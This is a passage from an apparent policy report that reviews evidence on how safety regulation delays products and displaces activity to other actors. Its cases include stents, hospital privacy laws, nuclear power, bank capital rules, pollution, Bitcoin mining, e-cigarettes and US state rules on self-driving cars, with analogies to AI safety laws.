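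Use of the stents in American trials rose over time and became steadier from month to month. The other stents showed neither change. In the 2015 version of their paper, Grennan and Town plotted the size of these monthly swings. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the swings started at about 0.7 for both groups. They fell to about 0.2 for the stents in trials, with most of the drop coming within a year, and stayed near 0.7 for the rest.

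The stents in the American trials were more popular from the start, and manufacturers may have chosen their best ones to test. But that can't explain why use of those stents kept growing, or why it became more predictable after starting out as erratic as use of the others. Grennan and Town also found no jump in European demand when a trial ended or the FDA approved a stent. Doctors seem to have responded to the results as researchers published them and presented them at conferences, and FDA approval itself added little.

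Gathering this information limited and delayed American doctors' access to stents. On average, they could choose from 11 stents, compared with 39 for European doctors. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the US ten months later. Four in five European stents never reached the US, but these made up only 23% of European use, so most of them were not popular.

Grennan and Town used an economic model to weigh the costs and benefits of stent testing. The model implies that the best trials would last at least 16 to 17 months longer than European rules required, which made American policy statistically indistinguishable from the ideal. European patients also benefited from American testing. If the US had lowered its testing to the European level, the value of stents to Europe would have fallen by 6.4%.

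The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. In the 2015 version, the ideal was at least seven months of extra testing, and Europe would have gained 20% from testing more. In the 2018 version, that gain was only 3% to 7%. Neither version counts stents that nobody developed because the trials would have cost too much. Both regions also checked basic safety, so the comparison shows the value of knowing how well a product works, not of keeping dangerous products off the market.

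Heart specialists are also unusual customers. They form a small community that follows trial results closely, and they have little other evidence because they rarely see how their own patients fare years later. A bank that employs people to evaluate AI models might respond similarly to published safety tests, but someone choosing a chatbot for homework probably wouldn't.

### Privacy laws and hospital records

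Legal protection doesn't always persuade customers to adopt a technology. Laws that keep medical records private could encourage hospitals to computerise, because patients would worry less about leaks, or discourage them by making records harder to share. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, Miller and Tucker (2008) tested which effect was stronger in American hospitals. Privacy laws are not safety rules, but the study is a rare test of whether legal reassurance raises adoption.

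By 2002, about half the states had laws limiting what patient information hospitals could disclose without permission. Those states were also larger and richer, which could affect hospitals' spending on technology. Miller and Tucker therefore looked only at the differences in law that they could trace to how much residents valued privacy. They measured this by how many people had joined the national "Do Not Call" list, which blocks telemarketers, and by opposition to national identity cards. They estimated that the privacy laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by 24%.

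The likely reason is that the laws made the records less useful. An electronic record is more useful when other hospitals can read it, for instance when a patient arrives unconscious in an emergency room. In states without a hospital privacy law, one hospital's adoption raised a neighbour's chance of adopting by about 7%, but in states with such a law the effect was close to zero. The laws also had no significant effect on adoption of software that offers no benefit from sharing data.

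The main weakness of Miller and Tucker's study is its measure of privacy tastes. People who dislike telemarketers and identity cards may also distrust electronic records, so their hospitals might have been slow to adopt them even without a privacy law. Comparing adoption before and after a state changes its law avoids this problem, and also suggests that privacy laws slow adoption. In states that removed their extra rules, adoption rose by 21%, compared with 11% in states that kept them, according to the University of Virginia (2009), where Miller taught. But Miller and Tucker had only 19 changes to study, 15 of which loosened protection. They also treated strict and mild laws alike, and did not try to measure what patients gained from better privacy.

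The American stent trials gave doctors a reason to use stents without changing the stents themselves. The privacy laws may have reassured some patients, but they removed much of the software's usefulness to hospitals. An AI safety rule could have either effect. Published test results would help customers choose a model, while a filter that also blocked legitimate medical questions would make the model less useful to a hospital.

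### The cost of nuclear power

Critics of safety regulation often cite American nuclear power, where the cost of building plants more than doubled each time the industry doubled its total capacity. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined how much of the increase came from safety rules.

Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings caused 72% of the increase in the cost of building a standard nuclear reactor design. In 1988, the Department of Energy's cost database listed several explanations, including the rapid growth of safety rules and the rework that followed when requirements changed during construction.

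Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much safety contributed to the rising cost of a nuclear plant's containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Its direct construction cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of that increase to safety compliance that interfered with work on the site, such as inspections and quality checks. Another 30% came from research and development, mostly a redesign of the building. The remaining 40% or so came from workers getting less done for reasons not directly tied to safety rules.

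Some of those reasons were ordinary problems on construction sites. In interviews, skilled workers said they spent 75% of their scheduled hours unproductively, often because tools or materials had not arrived or too many crews were working in the same space. Productivity fell across American construction, but it fell five to six times as fast at nuclear sites.

The 30% figure depends on how the researchers sorted the causes, and it could be too low. The redesign let the reactor cool itself in an emergency without an operator, which required a steel shell five times as thick. Eash-Gates and colleagues count this as research and development, although safety was one of its aims. Constant inspections may also have damaged morale, which the researchers count as a separate cause. The figure applies only to the containment building, whose direct cost was just 3% to 4% of the total in 1976 and 1987.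 *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that nuclear quality requirements account for 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of steel.

The evidence therefore falls well short of showing that safety rules caused the whole increase or that they hardly mattered. None of these figures shows how many reactors the rules prevented, because utilities also had to consider interest rates, public opposition and the price of other fuels.

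### What replaced Germany's reactors

Germany shows more clearly what happens when a technology shrinks for the sake of safety. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, it closed ten of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017. The closures were a political decision, not the result of compliance costs, but people still needed the electricity those reactors had supplied.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) uses a machine-learning model trained on hourly data to predict how much each power plant would have produced with and without the nuclear closures. Winters reports the annual results in *The Unintended Consequences*, a feature for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Quantities are in terawatt-hours (TWh).

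| Source of electricity | With the closures | Without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 |
| Net imports | −17.2 | −27.4 | +10.2 |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | 0 |

Other sources replaced essentially all the lost nuclear power, a leakage rate of about 100%. Coal supplied almost two-thirds of the replacement. By the same estimates, air pollution killed 8,550 people a year with the closures and would have killed 7,407 without them, a difference of more than 1,100. The closures would have saved lives overall only if accidents or waste from the reactors would have killed more than that many people in an average year.

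In 2020, Jarvis and colleagues estimated the social cost at $12 billion a year, with over 70% coming from these deaths. In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion. The death toll above predates that revision, so it may also be too high. Jarvis and colleagues still found that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

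The calculation also assumes that the closures had no effect on renewable energy. If they encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power sooner, the harm would be smaller. Electricity is also an extreme case of substitution, because customers can't tell which plant produced it. An AI user who loses access to one model may notice that the next one is worse, or decide not to use one at all.

### What makes a delay long

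The largest measured delays come from rules that forbid sale until a regulator approves the product. Much of that time is spent gathering evidence rather than waiting for the regulator's decision. Stents approved in the US had much larger published trials than those sold only in Europe, and Grennan and Town associate the extra patients with nine more months of testing, almost as long as the ten-month gap between the two markets. California, New York and Illinois don't require approval before a developer releases an AI model, so Peltzman's 60% is a poor forecast of their laws' effects. It would be more relevant to a law that required government review before release.

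*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* finds that approval times for medical devices had little to do with how technically novel a device was. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, an account of a talk by Stern, explains that the delays were procedural, because companies didn't know which data to collect and the FDA didn't know how to judge what it received. The first applicant had to settle these questions, and later ones benefited from the answers.

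Written guidance helped speed up approvals. After the FDA published guidance for nine kinds of device, approval times for later products fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Some of that drop may reflect the regulator's experience, since it can only write good guidance once it has learned something about the product. Even so, the time saved is nearly as large as the extra time it took to approve the first product of its kind. AI developers also lack written instructions under laws that specify no tests.

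The regulator also needs enough capable staff, as the backlog in heart drugs shows, and money alone may not provide them. Deadlines tied to company fees sped up drug reviews. But in a working paper for the Mercatus Center, Sun and Ferguson found no sign that the fees the US introduced for medical devices had shortened reviews as intended.

The cost of a delay depends on how long the product would otherwise earn money. Patents usually run from the date of filing, so a slow review leaves less time to sell the product under patent. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the EU's device rules, reports one model in which three extra years of protection for high-risk devices would raise development effort by 13%. For Stern's pioneers, the extra seven months took up 16% to 21% of the time they could expect to have the market to themselves. If an AI developer replaces its models every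 year, a seven-month wait would take up 60% of a model's life.

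## When have rules moved activity to less careful actors?

A delay matters more if customers turn to a less careful competitor in the meantime. Researchers have studied where activity went when it left regulated firms in banking, manufacturing, Bitcoin mining and e-cigarettes, and the amount that moved elsewhere varies widely. In Britain, banks that a rule didn't cover replaced about a third of the lending it eliminated. American manufacturers moved little of their activity abroad when air pollution law tightened. After China banned Bitcoin mining, miners elsewhere replaced the lost computing power in about six months. Only some of the studies tested whether the new actors were less careful.

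### British banks and their foreign neighbours

A capital requirement makes a bank fund part of its lending with money, mainly from shareholders, that can absorb losses. Under an 8% requirement, a bank with £100 million of loans (weighted for risk) needs £8 million of capital. The requirement makes the bank safer but raises its costs, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do.

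From 1998 to 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23% and averaging 10.8%. These minimums applied to British banks and to foreign banks' British subsidiaries, which are separate companies. Foreign banks' branches are legally part of the parent, so they followed its home country's rules, typically a flat 8%. A British bank and a foreign branch could therefore face different requirements for the same loan.

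In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) compared 104 regulated banks with 173 foreign branches. When a regulated bank's capital requirement rose by a tenth, say from 10% to 11%, it cut its lending by about 7%. The FSA set requirements mostly based on a bank's organisation and reporting systems, and changes in the requirement did not follow changes in loan losses, so it is less likely that bad loans caused both the higher requirements and the lending cuts.

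The branches lent more when their regulated competitors lent less. For each 1% that regulated banks cut from their lending growth, the branches added about 3% to theirs. The average branch lent only a fifteenth as much as the average regulated bank, but there were more branches, so the leakage rate was roughly:

3 × (1/15) × (173/104) ≈ 33%

This is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out companies that borrowed directly from abroad or issued bonds. Aiyar and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that some foreign banks with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans from one to the other, and that these shifts were larger than those between unrelated banks. In those cases the borrower stayed with the same banking group, but the loan came under different rules.

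Two-thirds of the lost lending did not go to the branches. A bank learns about a small company by dealing with it for years, and a new lender has to start again, negotiate a long contract and monitor the loan. Large international companies can switch more easily because lenders everywhere already know them.

The branches' parent banks had lower capital requirements, so each loan that moved had less required capital behind it. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because the leakage estimate measures how much the branches lent, not how many of their loans went bad. By the break-even calculation above, leakage of a third could cancel the benefit only if the loans that moved became more than three times as dangerous.

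### American mortgages

After the 2008 financial crisis, American banks faced tighter rules on mortgages. Shadow banks, lenders that take no deposits and so escape much of bank regulation, nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015, according to *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018).

Online lending was also improving in those years, so the growth alone is weak evidence of regulation's effect. Buchak and colleagues separated the two causes by comparing places where new burdens fell more heavily on banks with places where they fell less heavily. They studied higher capital requirements, the treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments, mortgage lawsuits, and the transfer of some lenders to a different federal supervisor. Banks shrank most where these burdens were heaviest, and shadow banks filled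 part of the gap.

To estimate how much each cause mattered nationally, the researchers built a model of the mortgage market, which attributes about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. In the 2017 draft, the estimates were up to 55% and 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’*. The finding that lending moved where rules tightened is firmer than these estimates, which depend on how the model describes borrowers and lenders. The 60% is a share of the shadow banks' growth, not of the banks' lost business, so it isn't a leakage rate.

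It is harder to tell whether shadow banks were less careful. Buchak and colleagues found in an earlier draft that shadow banks gained more market share among borrowers with weaker credit. Careless lenders would attract such borrowers, but so would careful ones if banks had stopped serving them. The online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan, and seem to have offered better service in return.

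These online lenders also depended almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. So although the lenders were outside bank regulation, their loans still had to meet Fannie and Freddie's standards. It also meant that Fannie and Freddie, and potentially taxpayers, could lose money if borrowers defaulted.

A later paper by Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, first titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, accounts for how banks and shadow banks adjust to each other. With those adjustments included, changes in capital requirements affect lending much less than disruptions to the market where lenders resell mortgages do. A regulator that looked only at banks would therefore misjudge how its rule affected borrowers.

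### Riskier lending abroad

A regulated bank can also take its own risks elsewhere. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, examined whether stricter rules in a bank's home country changed its lending abroad. They studied 155 banks in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, where western European banks own much of the industry.

The researchers measured risk by whether a bank lent to firms whose accounts no outside auditor had checked. About half the firms in the sample had unaudited accounts, which are more likely to contain serious errors. Surveys recorded which firms had wanted credit but not got it, including those that had not applied. The researchers compared towns in the same country. In the Czech Republic, for example, an Austrian bank might dominate one town and a Belgian bank another, so differences between Austrian and Belgian rules could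 affect who got a loan even though both towns had the same Czech rules.

Banks had lower lending standards abroad if their home countries put tighter limits on their side businesses, such as insurance, property and securities trading. Higher capital requirements at home had a similar but weaker effect. Both effects were stronger where the home country supervised its banks poorly.

Rules that protected banks from competition had the opposite effect. In a 2011 draft, Ongena and colleagues compared banks from home markets with high and low barriers to new competitors. The banks from protected markets lent more, but not to opaque firms. They were 6.4% less likely than the other banks to refuse firms with audited accounts, and just as likely to refuse firms with unaudited accounts.

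Ongena and colleagues suggest that banks look for profit abroad when rules reduce it at home, and feel less need to do so when rules keep competitors out, but they do not test this explanation. They also could not see which bank had refused which firm, and had to infer it from the banks present in each town. An unaudited firm may be a good borrower, so lower standards on this measure may not have led to more defaults.

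Of the banking studies, this one tests carelessness most directly, but it does not follow any customer from a regulated lender to an unregulated one. The extra risk appears in a Czech town, while the Belgian borrower stays in Belgium.

### Factories and clean air

Opponents of environmental laws have warned for decades that factories will leave for "pollution havens", countries with weaker rules. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) tested this claim on American multinationals after the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970.

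Every July the Environmental Protection Agency lists the counties that violate national standards for any of four pollutants. Polluting factories in a listed county must install pollution-control equipment and may have to change how they work, while existing factories elsewhere are essentially unregulated. Hanna could therefore compare companies in the same industry, and the same company in different years, by how many of their factories were in listed counties.

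The regulation led multinationals in polluting industries to hold 5.3% more assets abroad and produce 9% more there. Because these companies owned much more at home than abroad, the extra foreign assets came to only about 0.6% of what they owned in polluting industries in the United States, according to Hanna's 2006 working paper.

When Hanna simply compared companies with many regulated factories to companies with few, the estimated effect was more than twice as large as in the more careful comparison. Part of that larger estimate came not from the law but from other differences between the companies, such as size, that influence how much they invest abroad.

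Most of the response came from large companies, which seem to have expanded at foreign sites they already had. Hanna found no sign that regulation led companies to start new foreign investments or enter more countries. The companies also did not favour poor countries, which held less than a quarter of their foreign assets. Raising output in Canada or Germany does not obviously shift production to a less careful place, though Hanna did not measure the foreign factories' emissions.

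Some companies may instead have moved to another American county. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2014) describes a study that found the listed counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to the others between 1972 and 1987, or 3.4% of US manufacturing employment. Some of those jobs probably went to the unlisted counties, so the national loss was smaller. Dechezleprêtre and Sato conclude that rules are more likely to shift jobs within a country than across borders, because domestic moves are easier.

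Such a move can be harmless or even helpful. Soot is thickest near its source, so a factory that leaves a crowded, polluted county for an emptier one may hurt fewer people even with the same equipment. A local rule on soot can therefore still reduce harm when many factories move. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a local rule on carbon fails if much of the pollution moves elsewhere.

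### Why most factories stayed

Other research on pollution rules also mostly finds limited relocation. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2017 review found some short-run adverse effects on trade, employment and plant location, concentrated in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects are small compared with general trends in production.

Low compliance costs are one likely reason environmental rules haven't moved more factories. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reported in a 2014 brief that American manufacturers spent an average of 0.4% of their turnover on compliance in 2005, and that paper, steel and oil-refining companies spent about 1%. A company would rarely abandon a working factory, its staff and its customers to save 1% of turnover. Even a larger burden can leave most of an industry in place. One study they cite estimated that American air quality rules cost manufacturers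 $21 billion a year, or 8.8% of their profits, through lower productivity.

Some governments also paid companies to stay. When the EU began charging for carbon emissions in 2005, power companies' spending on fuel and materials rose by 5% to 8%. Cement and steel companies had no such increase because they received most of their emission permits free. The fact that they didn't leave in large numbers is therefore weak evidence of what a full carbon price would have done.

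Distance also affects where production moves. If German rules make a heavy product more expensive, a Polish factory can supply German customers more cheaply than a Peruvian one can. Feddersen (2013), in *Pollution Havens*, tested this with data from 49 countries that together produce over 90% of the world's output, and found that manufacturing was larger in countries with easy access to markets that had strict environmental rules. In 2011, Europe's glass container industry said production would grow in Belarus, North Africa, Russia and Ukraine if EU costs rose.

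Forecasts of how much activity would move have been unreliable. Feddersen notes that economic models of the same climate agreement have estimated leakage rates from below zero, meaning that foreign emissions also fall, to above 100%. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how easily buyers switch and how production responds.

*Globalization and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds no evidence that manufacturing emissions moved to or from the United States after 1990. The United States has regulated greenhouse gases less strictly than many other rich countries, so dirty industries should have moved there if weak rules attracted them.

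These findings come from a period when countries' rules differed modestly. Dechezleprêtre and Sato warn that relocation could increase if the differences grow. They add that researchers still lack a good way to compare how strict different countries' rules are, which may hide some of the effect.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next batch of transactions to the currency's public record, and the winner receives new coins. Their computers need little more than electricity and an internet connection, and a miner can pack them into a shipping container.

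In the spring of 2021, China had almost half of the world's Bitcoin mining. It then ordered mines to close, citing financial risk and energy use. By August, the American share had risen from 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The Bitcoin network's total computing power fell by about half at first but recovered by the end of the year.

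Bitcoin's design encourages this shift. The network issues new coins at a nearly constant rate, however many machines compete for them. When Chinese miners switched off, every remaining machine earned more, so anyone who could add a machine had more reason to do so. An ordinary industry that loses half its producers might sell less at a higher price, but Bitcoin kept issuing coins at almost the same rate.

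The mining that replaced China's was dirtier. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (De Vries and colleagues, 2022) estimated that renewable sources supplied about 42% of the Bitcoin network's electricity in 2020 and 25% in August 2021. Emissions per unit of electricity rose by about 17%. Many Chinese miners had used cheap hydropower during the rainy season, while their replacements relied more on American gas and Kazakh coal.

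Those estimates of the electricity source are based on where miners appear to be, and miners can disguise their location. Cambridge's later figures put about a fifth of the world's mining back in China by the start of 2022, despite the ban. Some of the apparent move was therefore miners hiding where they were, and the energy mix may have changed less than estimated.

### E-cigarettes without permission

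The FDA's rules on e-cigarettes apply to anyone who sells in the United States, wherever the product was made. Many foreign products still arrived without the required permission, even though requiring it of foreign and domestic manufacturers alike should keep the rules from moving activity abroad.

Manufacturers of e-cigarettes already on sale had to apply to the FDA for authorisation by September 2020 and show that each product was appropriate for public health. They applied for millions of products, mostly flavoured liquids, and the agency turned down nearly all of them. Its first refusals on scientific grounds, in August 2021, covered about 55,000 flavoured products from three small companies. By the end of July 2024 the agency had authorised 34 products, all from brands owned by large tobacco companies.

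Disposable products' share of e-cigarette units sold in shops rose from about 25% in January 2020 to 52% in December 2022, according to retail data published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Most disposables came from China, and few had authorisation. The data exclude online sales and specialist vape shops, where unauthorised products may be even more common.

The FDA's enforcement priorities also contributed to the shift, alongside authorisation. In early 2020 the agency decided to act against flavoured cartridges for reusable devices, which were popular with teenagers, before disposables. Customers who liked the flavours could switch to a disposable on the same shelf. This switching came from the FDA treating the two products differently, so it would have happened even if every manufacturer had been American.

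Companies that ignored the FDA skipped the review of their ingredients and manufacturing, so regulators know less about their products. Those products are not necessarily more toxic than those of the small companies the FDA refused. The number of American school pupils who vape fell from more than 5 million in 2019 to about 1.6 million in 2024, according to the government's National Youth Tobacco Survey. The pandemic and a higher legal age for buying tobacco may explain some of that fall, which happened even though unauthorised sales grew.

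### Four conditions for displacement

Four factors help explain why much activity moved in some of these cases and little in others: how easily the activity could move, whether the regulator could stop outsiders, how close a substitute those outsiders offered, and how much complying cost relative to revenue.

| Case | Mobility of the activity | Enforcement against outsiders | Closeness of substitutes | Cost as a share of revenue | What moved |
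|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank lending | High for banks with a local branch | None; the law excluded branches | Close for large borrowers, weaker for small ones | No direct figure; average minimum of about 11% against 8% for branches | About a third of lost lending |
| US mortgages | High | Bank rules did not apply, but loan buyers set standards | Close | No direct figure | Shadow banks' share nearly doubled, about 60% of it due to regulation |
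| US manufacturing | Low, except for firms with foreign plants | Little control over foreign plants | Close, but transport is costly | About 0.4% on average, 1% in dirty industries | Foreign assets worth 0.6% of domestic ones |
| Bitcoin mining | Very high | None outside China, incomplete inside | Identical | 100% of Chinese revenue | Nearly all the lost computing power |
| US e-cigarettes | High; products are small and cheap to ship | Legal power, but weak in practice | Close, often with preferred flavours | 100% of legal revenue from a refused product | Disposables rose from 25% to 52% of units |

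The extreme cases differ most clearly in cost. A ban takes all of a firm's legal revenue, so anyone who wants to stay in business has to move or break the law. Most firms can pay 0.4% of turnover and carry on. But cost alone does not explain the British result, where about three extra percentage points of capital shifted a third of the lost lending. The branches that took on this lending were already open, already lending to the same industries and legally free to lend more.

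When rules reduce an activity in one place, more of it reappears elsewhere if customers will accept a close substitute. Bitcoin mined in Texas is the same to buyers as Bitcoin mined in Sichuan, and German households could not tell coal power from the nuclear power it replaced. A small company's bank loan is harder to replace because it depends on what the lender knows about the borrower.

Enforcement depends on how easily regulators can find products and their sellers, as well as on the wording of the law. Dechezleprêtre and Sato note that limits on car emissions affect domestic and foreign manufacturers equally. The e-cigarette rule also covered imports, but it was harder to enforce because any willing shopkeeper can stock disposable vapes, while cars are sold through dealers and must be registered. A company that sells AI services to large businesses is about as easy to find as a car manufacturer,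 but customs officers can't intercept an open-weight model when someone downloads it.

Some stages of a business can be easier to move than others. Training a frontier model ties a developer to a large data centre for months, which makes it more like steelmaking than Bitcoin mining, but the finished model can serve customers from almost anywhere. Spare capacity may also matter, since the multinationals in Hanna's study that responded to regulation were mostly large and expanded where they already operated.

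A single unfavourable condition can be enough to keep displacement small. For example, American regulators could not reach factories abroad that made similar goods, but moving there cost more than complying. These are only five cases, and researchers may have chosen to study them because something visibly moved. The table also doesn't show whether the new actor was less careful. Only the Bitcoin mining case has a direct estimate of greater harm per unit.

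Product testing can be much easier to move than production. When California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars in December 2016, the company sent the cars to Arizona by truck the next day.

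## What happened when US states regulated self-driving cars differently?

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for AI safety rules because developers of the same AI product could choose between strict and loose rules for years. California required a permit for any test of a self-driving car on public roads, while Arizona required none. Uber could have kept its test cars in San Francisco by getting the permit, which cost $150.

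### Uber's refusal

The fee covered ten vehicles and 20 drivers for a year, according to Autoblog (2014). A company also had to have $5 million of insurance or similar cover, train its drivers, and first test its vehicles under controlled conditions. It had to report every crash and every time a driver was forced to take over, and the reports were public, according to IT Pro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco* (2016). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it could issue a permit within 72 hours of receiving a complete application, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). Twenty companies, including Google, Tesla and Ford, already had permits.

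Uber started carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco in December 2016 without applying for a permit. Anthony Levandowski, an Uber vice president, argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that the law covered only cars that could drive without a human monitoring them, which Uber's could not. He compared them to Tesla's Autopilot, which needed no permit. The law's wording left some room for this argument. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2020), a set of proposed rule changes, would add a clause under which having a human monitor does not affect whether a car counts as an autonomous test vehicle.

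The fee and the three-day wait are too small to explain the refusal. Levandowski called it a matter of principle. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog alleged that Uber wanted to avoid public reports, in *Uber Refusing to Get Robot Car Permits to Keep Test Data Secret*. If so, the company had something to hide. On the first day, a bystander filmed an Uber car running a red light, which the company blamed on the human driver. Uber also admitted that its cars had a "problem" recognising bike lanes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Losing battle over self-driving cars in SF, Uber moves tests to Arizona* (2016).

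After California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed them. But Uber had planned to start tests in Arizona in August 2016, four months before the dispute, according to emails that 12 News, a Phoenix television station, obtained from the governor's office. Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017) reports that by March 2017 Uber had decided to seek the permit after all. The DMV granted it that month. California's rule therefore added 16 cars to a programme that already existed in Arizona, and interrupted Uber's self-driving tests in California for about three months.

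### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. It also failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard at that point if braking could only soften the crash, and relied on the operator to take over. It had also disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever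 its system was driving. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's safety practices. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

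The NTSB also named Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's self-driving oversight committee had met only twice and that no state body had collected safety information from the companies. Uber never had to file even a statement, because each of its cars had someone in the driver's seat.

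California's permit might not have prevented the crash either, because Uber already held one when it happened. The stricter state had approved a company with the same management and weak safety practices. California required trained operators who actively monitored the road, but the conditions the NTSB lists do not include a second operator or working emergency brakes. The NTSB also notes the criticism that a developer can lower its count in California's public reports on driver takeovers by letting the car continue when a more cautious company would have the human take control.

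Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, responded to the crash more directly. In its July 2018 guidance, the state asked developers to use either two operators or one with extra training in any test above 25 mph. Applying for approval was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied because they valued the official endorsement.

Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car and kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Arizona still had no application process in November 2019, so any other developer could legally test there as Uber had. In December 2020, Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora.

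### California suspends Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), did apply for California's permits. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services separately from the DMV, let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

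The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, judging the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal regulators, and agreed in November 2024 to pay a $500,000 fine. So California's permit system had not screened out a company that would mislead its regulators, but it gave the state an easy way to stop the company's driverless operations.

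Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, including in Arizona and Texas, where it was still allowed to run them. In spring 2024 it returned to the roads in Phoenix with human drivers, several months before it did the same in the San Francisco area. That December GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

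### Waymo under both sets of rules

Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, is the main survivor. According to the NTSB, California had approved 62 permits for tests with a human operator by January 2019, but only one, Waymo's, for tests without an operator. Waymo still opened its driverless service in Arizona first. Anyone in its Phoenix service area could ride from October 2020, while paying passengers in San Francisco had to wait until August 2023.

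California's two-agency approval process explains only part of that nearly three-year gap, because San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive. Even so, Arizona's loose rules attracted a careful developer as well as a careless one, and its residents got a useful service sooner.

Waymo announced in August 2024 that it was providing 100,000 paid rides a week. By November 2026 it was providing more than half a million, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, counts 15 cities with Waymo service. Fortune also reports that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

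The analysis covers far more driving than any of Uber's tests did, but Waymo produced it, and it compares Waymo's cars with human drivers. It can't show whether California's rules made the cars safer, because Waymo also runs them in states with looser rules. An average can also hide a specific weakness, such as the one Waymo's cars had on freeways.

In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides after several of its cars drove into closed construction zones. It had started to restore them by late July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). On November 5, three Waymo cars entered another closure, on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that on November 11, California's DMV called the company's driverless cars an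 "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

Waymo says the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. The state therefore acted on a pattern of near misses, whereas Arizona had suspended Uber only after a death. The restriction was narrow, since city rides continued.

The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV has given no timeline for its decision. By November 30, Waymo had issued two more safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

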